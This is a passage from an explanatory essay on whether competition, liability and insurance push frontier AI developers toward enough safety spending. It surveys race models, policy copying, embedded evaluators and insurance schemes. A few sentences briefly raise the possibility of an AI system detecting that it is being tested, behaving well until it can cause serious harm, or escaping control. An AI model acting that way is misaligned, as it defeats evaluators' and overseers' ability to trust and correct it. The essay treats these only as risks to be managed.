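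Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how this works. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it tries to show by example that responsible practices are possible. His best illustration is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

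Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they come from many uncoordinated decisions, and he thinks people underestimate them for that reason. Smith's butcher supplies meat because customers will pay for it, while an AI company in Amodei's example adopts X because people it wants to hire care about X. The pressure therefore depends on how much those people care. The pressure also works best for practices that outsiders can see. Before joining, a candidate can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell how carefully the company checks its training.

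The evidence for the recruiting effect comes mostly from Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire X, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it. That could still make the industry safer, at least until rivals noticed their mistake.

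The benefit to the leader is less obvious. Once every company adopts the same safety practice, it no longer helps Anthropic recruit. A company that only wanted profit would prefer to keep its safety advantages to itself, but Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's. The race to the top therefore relies on commercial pressure to move the followers, but the leader needs a motive besides profit.

### What rivals have copied

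The best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company adopted voluntarily in September 2023 and which called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Reviewing its own record, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Some companies also built filters similar to Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such plans, so a voluntary practice also contributed to correction by reform.

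Timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic was the cause. *Two Anthropics*, a post on Dubach's personal blog, suggests that large laboratories under similar pressure from regulators may have developed similar policies in parallel. Anthropic also found that its example had limits. It could maintain its current safeguards on its own, but it warned that the strongest ones, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, might be impossible without collective action.

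Rivals can also copy a company's retreat from its safety commitments. The same review announced that Anthropic was replacing some of its plans for future safeguards with commitments it considered more realistic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI hoped that other companies would imitate the new public risk reports, but worried that those companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

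A more recent case is the use of *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company and check its safety practices. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would take part. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

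Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI also faced pressures besides Anthropic's example. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company presented the programme as fulfilling an agreement with the White House. Still, no law required OpenAI to let outsiders in, and it did so after a rival had.

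### Whether leading the race speeds it up

The main objection to Anthropic's strategy is that the company gets much of its influence from building some of the most capable AI in the world. When a leading company releases a better model, its rivals hurry to catch up. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

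Amodei argues that too many companies and countries can build powerful AI for stopping to be feasible. He also believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, so the important thing is how carefully people build it. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy.

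Giving up revenue is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but not that it makes the world safer. That depends on how much more careful its rivals have become because of it, and how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose that Anthropic's example cuts the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 8 percent, but its presence in the race leaves the world one year less for safety research. The trade is worthwhile only if that year would have reduced the chance by less than 2 percentage points.

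In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down. He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If he is right, Anthropic did little harm by speeding up AI development in its early years, but the same defence doesn't apply to 2026.

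Anthropic might keep some of its influence without leading. Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on first place. But if Anthropic fell behind, it could lose sales it needs to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

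## The critical view: why competing developers may spend too little on safety

A company that has to keep up with its rivals to pay its bills may be less careful than its managers would like. Critics of market self-correction think most frontier developers are in this position. They argue that the pressures that make other competitive industries safe are unusually weak in AI, though few of them object to competition in general.

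### What keeps other industries safe

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the basic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies normally make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set standards. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that markets, courts and regulators have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

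They expected all of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge a model's safety. They could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is dangerous if one accident could be irreversible. Courts act after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay for it. Regulators need technical knowledge that they mostly lack, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. If AI improves in sudden jumps, a developer might gain such a large lead that it no longer has to care what customers think. Governments have passed some laws on frontier AI since 2019, but a requirement to publish a safety plan is much easier to meet than a requirement to put a new drug through clinical trials.

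Competition that leaves companies worse off can either help or hurt the public. A price war lowers companies' profits but benefits customers, so governments forbid companies to agree to keep prices high. When factories compete by dumping their waste instead of treating it, the companies may end up worse off, and so do people downstream. Askell and colleagues think a race to cut safety resembles the dumping. Tsoy's model, in which travel agencies spend more on safety than is best for them as a group, is closer to a price war.

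Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case. They don't believe this, since many people at AI companies care about the consequences of their work, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### A free-market economist's worry

The economist James Miller comes to a similar conclusion, though he loved markets, took his doctorate at the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he says he now thinks markets are probably leading us to build a superintelligence that kills everyone.

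Miller's argument starts with a noisy bakery. Its customers won't pay extra for quiet, because one person's purchases make no noticeable difference to the noise. But the bakery has only a few neighbours, so it can settle with them, perhaps by giving them free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, it has too many victims to bargain with, but a government can measure the smoke and limit it. If the smoke harms the whole planet, governments have to agree with one another, which they do slowly and badly. If the harm also comes decades after the profits, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. People may also disagree about whether the smoke is harmful at all. Each change takes away a remedy that worked before, and he thinks the risk of extinction from AI combines all these difficulties.

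He doesn't expect individual conscience to help much. A researcher who quits makes a difference only to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. Everyone involved could see the danger and be willing to give up a lot of money to reduce it, yet still carry on. One reader objected that this may excuse researchers but not chief executives, who decide how their companies spend money. That is fair, although a chief executive who slows down alone may only move the work to another company.

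Miller would consider letting AI companies collude to slow the race. Adam Smith thought that people in the same trade seldom met without conspiring against the public, but Miller thinks some collusion might now be the lesser evil. He admits that it could make the companies far too powerful.

### What a month of testing is worth

Some invented numbers show how far a company's interest could differ from everyone else's. A company has a new model ready, and another month of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of its economic output, and would wipe out the company, which is worth $1 trillion. Waiting would cost the company $20 billion.

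On average, the month of testing saves the world $500 billion (0.5 percent of $100 trillion). It saves the company only $5 billion (0.5 percent of $1 trillion), because a company can't lose more than everything it has. The delay costs $20 billion, so the company releases the model without testing. It would wait only if the month cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points, whereas a cut of 0.02 points would be enough to make the delay worthwhile for the world. The company already knows the risk exactly, so better information wouldn't change its decision.

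Now suppose there are three such companies, each with a model ready and each able to cut the risk by half a point. A company that waits alone loses $20 billion, of which $12 billion is business that goes to rivals and $8 billion comes from making sales a month late. If all three wait, they don't lose customers to one another, so each loses only the $8 billion. The chance of catastrophe falls by 1.5 points, which is worth $15 billion to each company. Each ends up $7 billion better off, but none of them would wait alone.

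A cautious company therefore mostly protects others and loses some of its customers to rivals. Economists who model the AI race disagree mainly about how strong these effects are and whether companies can overcome them. Even companies that overcame both effects would still count only the $3 trillion they themselves stand to lose.

### Racing for a prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

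When nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which their skill can vary. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. A team's caution does it some good only if it wins, and the more teams there are, the less likely that is. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

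When the teams can see each other's skill, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead. It can be careful if the runner-up is far behind, but it takes no precautions if the two are level. This is awkward for Cowen because he wants a rough tie, which may be when companies have the most to gain from neglecting safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total budget among more companies shifts money from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

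That can make sense for each company. Suppose that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A catastrophe costs every company $1 trillion, and a success earns the winner $1 trillion. On average, the winner loses $200 billion, but a company that stays out while somebody else builds AGI loses $600 billion. All of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody else is going to build it, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

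This reasoning depends on each company believing that others will build AGI anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company could convincingly promise to slow down, its rivals would slow down too. They also think the pressure to keep up may explain why some companies spend billions on AI while asking for regulation, since a rule for everyone would ease that pressure. But a limit on computing power could backfire when only a few companies are competing, because they might have used some of the extra resources for safety.

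### When the danger slows the race

Companies can also watch one another and change speed in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at full speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can either race or practise *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

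Suppose a company at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 percent, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast. If both companies race, each one's profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, profits grow by 2.5 percent, so slowing down lowers each company's growth by 2.5 percentage points a year. If the yearly risk from getting ahead of safety knowledge is lower than that, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that lasting restraint is impossible, because either company would do better by racing.

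A company has more to lose by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. It gives up half of its own 20 percent growth, or 10 points a year, while its rival keeps gaining on it. If the yearly risk is between 2.5 and 10 percent, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Above 10 percent, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so all-out racing can't last.

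This gives some support to the idea that danger restrains selfish companies, but the danger has to be very large. In this example, the companies would race for twenty years at a yearly risk of 2 percent, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster. As in the testing example, they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to slow down.

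Secrecy makes restraint harder because the longer a company can hide a model's development from its rival, the larger the lead it can build before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough.

Trust matters too. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers companies that can stop but can't start again. If each can see at once when the other stops, they stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If the news arrives slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster news isn't always better, though, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

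### Releasing too early, or too late

A company also has to decide when to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release now or spend one period testing first. A company that releases early while its rival waits keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both products have the same dangerous flaw, and that testing would certainly find it. Safe products earn a total of $1 billion in each of two periods. Unsafe ones cost a total of $5 billion in damages, and the companies then withdraw them. If both companies wait, each can expect to make $400 million. If both release early, each can expect $300 million. The results when only one releases early depend on how much of the market it keeps:

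| Market share the early company keeps | Profit from releasing early alone | Profit from waiting while the other releases | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $280 million | $320 million | Both wait |
| 70% | $360 million | $240 million | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | $440 million | $160 million | Both release |

At 80 percent, each company releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. At 70 percent, neither wants to be the first to release early, but each would do so if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

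Competition can also make companies wait too long to release their products. When testing is unreliable and the products are very similar, each company wants its rival to release first so it can learn about flaws from the rival's accidents. When the risk is very high, no company releases early, whether or not the companies compete. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not an AI system that has already helped someone release a pathogen.

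### How much a common rule might help

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two drawbacks of caution for a developer: most of the benefit goes to others, and rivals gain an advantage. The inputs to Gan's model are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of how dangerous real companies' AI is.

Three companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable. Each also spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. More time before the most capable systems arrive generally reduces the danger, because safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize worth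 half of the industry's total value, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan compares this race with a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor, so none falls behind by obeying it. The rule is the one that would maximize the three companies' combined profit.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
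|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They act separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The rule ignores harm to anyone outside the three companies, yet it makes the transition almost four times as long. In this scenario, racing is very bad even for the companies' shareholders.

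The companies race anyway because each one, acting alone, would need a much larger reduction in risk to accept another month's delay than they would need acting together. Together, they would accept the month if it removed at least 0.25 percent of cumulative risk (the monthly risks added up), enough to make up for getting their profits later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger its research creates, so the month would have to remove three times as much, or 0.75 percent. It also risks losing the prize, which raises the figure to 8.3 percent.

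Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that share. The calculation therefore doesn't measure how much the prize matters. It does show that impatience for profits and the shared danger can't explain such a fast race by themselves.

How much each cause contributes also depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the reward for speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If each company instead takes into account all the danger from its own research but still competes for the reward, the chance falls only to 33 percent. Averaged over both orders, the reward accounts for about 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The causes multiply each other's effects, because a company that ignores most of the danger will take large risks even for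 a modest reward.

The 75 percent figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Many people would consider 75 percent far too high. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, and the prize explains less than half of the gap. If the starting figure is below about 12 percent, no reward for speed can reproduce the race that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys don't ask specifically about a transition at full speed.

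The ideal rule would also be very hard to put into practice. Spending 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research is close to stopping it, and the research finishes in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. The model leaves out foreign competitors and what customers lose by waiting years for better AI. The version that adds at most a year is easier to imagine adopting, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

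If just one company limits itself to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

Complete openness works as well as the common rule in this model. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all of them equally. Each company would then have the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole. In practice, companies release some work late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Gan also assumes the catastrophe is an AI that escapes control. Publishing everything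 might make deliberate misuse easier, which could outweigh the benefit.

### Is there really a prize?

All of these arguments for a race depend on speed bringing some lasting advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that it does. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. AI has no finish line, and its products have few *network effects*, which make a service more valuable as more people use it and so help the first company keep its customers. Knowledge also leaks quickly. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model secret, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the idea worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

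They recognise one possible exception, self-improving AI, which might give its owner a lead that keeps growing. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this. Choi and colleagues think being first also has more ordinary advantages, because a company can learn from its users' data, use its best model to help build the next one, and keep customers whose AI agents have learned their habits.

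If Arbel and Tokson are right, racing should be weaker but needn't disappear. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, which is still very high. Askell and colleagues had also considered a race without a finish line, and argued that companies would still hurry to stay ahead as long as leading was moderately valuable. They accepted, though, that late entrants often do better than pioneers.

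Companies may also race for a permanent lead that none of them can win. Trout assumes that the leaders of AI companies are basically rational people who believe the winner will decide humanity's fate. Even if that belief is wrong, they may cut corners on safety until experience changes their minds. Frequent changes at the top of the rankings should make a permanent lead seem less likely, but they can also convince every company that it could take the lead next.

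### Would a selfish company race towards disaster?

Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest another objection. Even a self-interested company doesn't want to be destroyed, so a high enough risk should make racing unattractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument about both companies and countries.

The essay's author argues that AI may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each would choose the stag if sure that the other would help. Whether AI fits this description depends on the chance of doom, p, the value of winning, W, and the size of the loss from doom, D. If one side has stopped, the other gains nothing by continuing when

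p > W / (W + D)

Once the risk of doom is high enough, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so they need a way to check on each other but don't need punishments. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. The essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of at least 10 percent.

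However, a stag hunt can also end with both hunters chasing rabbits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a common disaster may not stop a race. If a rival is going to build dangerous AI anyway, a company faces the same danger whether or not it races, so it compares only winning with losing. For the same reason, the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value.

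These arguments rest on different assumptions about what a company can change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes the world safer immediately, and its rival can see this and respond. In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed for the whole transition and controls only part of the danger, so all three race despite a 75 percent chance of ruin. Real companies can change course, but they can't see everything a rival does internally.

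Executives also disagree about the risk. One who puts the chance of doom at 30 percent may face a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice if rivals do the same. A rival who puts it at 2 percent may still do better by racing, so the worried executive can't rely on the rival's self-interest. A high risk therefore makes a voluntary truce possible if every company believes the risk is high, but a single confident company may be enough to prevent one.

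### Why models of ordinary accidents point the other way

In most of the race models, competition makes companies spend less on safety, whereas in Tsoy's model it makes travel agencies spend more. The main reason is that the models cover different risks. Bad advice from one agency's chatbot costs that agency money and leaves its rivals unharmed. In the race models, one company's catastrophe ruins all of them, so the company that worked hardest to prevent it gains no advantage over the others and may even have fallen behind by taking the time.

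A developer can therefore guard against some risks while neglecting others. Trout expects fierce competition to make developers invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell and may be less likely to do something disastrous. But Trout thinks the leading companies neglect research into catastrophes that future models might cause. Customers choosing between chatbots today cannot tell whether anyone has done that research.

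## The view that markets work once firms must pay for the harm they cause

Some economists and lawyers accept most of the critics' case but still want to rely on markets to manage much of the risk from AI. They would make each company pay for the damage it does to other people. In the earlier example, the company that skipped a month of testing would have finished testing if it had expected to pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

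Economists have recommended charging firms for externalities, the harm they do to others, since Arthur Pigou proposed it in 1920. The idea suits AI because a developer knows more than any official about which precautions work. The law can set what a developer must pay for an accident and let the developer find the cheapest way to prevent one. A new liability law or insurance requirement is a reform rather than the market correcting itself, but it relies on the same self-interest that optimists trust.

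### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

The simplest way to charge for harm is to let victims sue, but a company can't pay more than it has. A person or firm is *judgment-proof* when it can't pay the damages a court could order. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

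How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Suppose the person with $30,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing the $100,000 accident, and a $2,500 precaution would cut the chance to 5 percent. The precaution prevents $5,000 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. Under strict liability it saves this person only $1,500 (5 percent of $30,000), so they skip it. Under negligence it frees them from liability, which saves $3,000 (10 percent of $30,000), so they take it.

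Negligence is hard to apply to AI, though, because a court has to decide how much care was enough, and frontier developers have no settled standard. A developer that meets the standard also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to build the system at all.

Frontier developers are very valuable, but they can still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom OpenAI has since hired as head of strategic futures (Transformer, *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*). Somebody uses a model from Anthropic, worth $800 billion, for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. A lawsuit for that amount would bankrupt the company several times over. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such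 harms if doing so costs them money now.

Baker tries to work out how little the company would gain by preventing the attack. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society on average. Baker assumes that the company would collapse after losing $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, so preventing the attack is worth only $40 million to the company.

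The shortfall in spending is smaller than this gap suggests, because the first precautions usually do the most good. On Baker's assumptions, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. But the extra $22 million would cut the remaining risk more than tenfold.

### Charging for near misses

A company that can't pay for a catastrophe may be able to pay for a smaller accident that came close to one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses this idea to propose that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that can be compensated and the developer's conduct also risked harm too large for anyone to compensate. The punitive damages would be for the larger risk.

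In Baker's example, the company ignores $460 million of the average harm. Suppose its conduct also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a lesser accident, in which an AI agent breaks into a few businesses and does $100 million of damage. If courts added $46 billion to what the company owed for that accident, its average costs would rise by $460 million, equal to the harm it ignores. The company could afford to pay, and courts could make it do so before a catastrophe happened.

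A court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which experts can't agree on. The award would also be 460 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's plan would therefore need a change in the law, and even then it might not survive a constitutional challenge.

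The plan might also lead developers to prevent or hide small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, training agents not to commit petty break-ins may do nothing to stop an AI system that behaves well until it can do serious damage. Weil would therefore set the highest damages for small harms that a developer can't easily prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely. That would make the court's job even harder. Some catastrophes may also happen without a near miss first.

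Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would insure against disasters too large for private insurers, and developers of the largest models would have to join the scheme and pay fees based on their risk, which would help fund safety research. Trout concedes that even governments could not pay the damages from a catastrophe that threatened human existence. The fees could still make developers more careful, because they would have to pay them whether or not victims could ever be compensated.

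### What courts have done so far

The lawsuits AI companies have faced are about much smaller harms. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Later that year the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlement meant the court never ruled on when a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death. Other families, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, have sued OpenAI over suicides.

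OpenAI won a defamation case in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court found, among other things, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

Anthropic had to pay much more. In 2025 it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, about $3,000 a book, for downloading books from pirate libraries. The copyright holders had advantages that most third parties lack. They could identify the books, and American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so they didn't need to prove how much each had lost.

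Developers take the threat of lawsuits seriously enough to lobby over it. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability, but withdrew its support in May and endorsed compulsory safety audits instead. Liability is becoming stricter in the European Union, where a revised directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. This lets people injured by a defective program claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent.

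### What insurers can add

Insurers make more money when their clients have fewer accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers of boilers, buildings and cars inspect their clients, require them to meet safety standards, and charge riskier ones more. If insurers did the same for AI, a developer that made a risky decision would pay a higher premium when it next renewed its policy, even if no accident had happened yet.

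An insurer may also value precautions that its clients ignore. A post for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street has good reason to. A company that insured several frontier developers might similarly want them to share a safety technique.

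Shavell showed that insurance can also make people less careful. Suppose an electricity company with $200 million has to buy $1 billion of insurance for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium, and the company no longer has its own $200 million at risk. Compulsory insurance improves safety only when insurers can observe how careful their clients are. Shavell developed this point further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

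Insurers would find that hard with AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information that companies keep private. Google has taken part in a pilot in which it couldn't see the evaluator's test questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the questions stops a company from preparing for them, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

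Companies that could cause huge losses also have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If someone with only $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear.

The largest losses create a problem for the insurers themselves. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. It can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the clients use the same AI model, and one flaw would affect them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion.

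Some insurers have become wary of covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with one AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

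Specialist insurers see a business opportunity. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, arranges cover for AI agents that meet its safety standard, and the voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained this cover in early 2026. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suggested in an interview with Fortune (2026) that large corporate customers might start to demand independent audits of the models they buy.

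More capital would help with some of the larger risks. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds for hurricanes, and investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. But the whole market for these bonds was worth roughly $60 billion at the end of 2025, about 1 percent of the damage in Ball's example.

Governments can also ask insurers to estimate the damage from a disaster before it happens. AI Frontiers describes an annual American survey that in 2026 asked terrorism insurers to imagine a plane destroying data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disabled a large cloud provider. A similar survey about AI accidents would at least show where one failure could affect many clients.

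### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant, and companies didn't want to build reactors that could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million.

Since then, Congress has replaced the government's share with money from the industry. The operator of a large plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, so a similar accident in the United States could cost more than ten times the limit.

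The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but the shared bill gives every operator a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates all their plants, and a plant with a poor rating may pay more for insurance. The government also requires anyone who runs a commercial reactor to hold a federal licence, so it doesn't rely on these incentives alone.

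A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a similar system of shared liability for AI. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. A careless rival would then be a financial threat to the whole industry, so companies would have a reason to monitor one another and share safety techniques. But the damage could exceed even their combined wealth. The post cites an estimate that covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Developers in countries that didn't join the scheme could also ignore it, and their models would still be available to download.

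### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a market for oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is one of the critics who argued in 2019 that the usual pressures for safety are weak in AI. Under their plan, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Every car company has to hire one. The regulators set requirements, check that their clients follow them, and may build their own software to monitor the cars.

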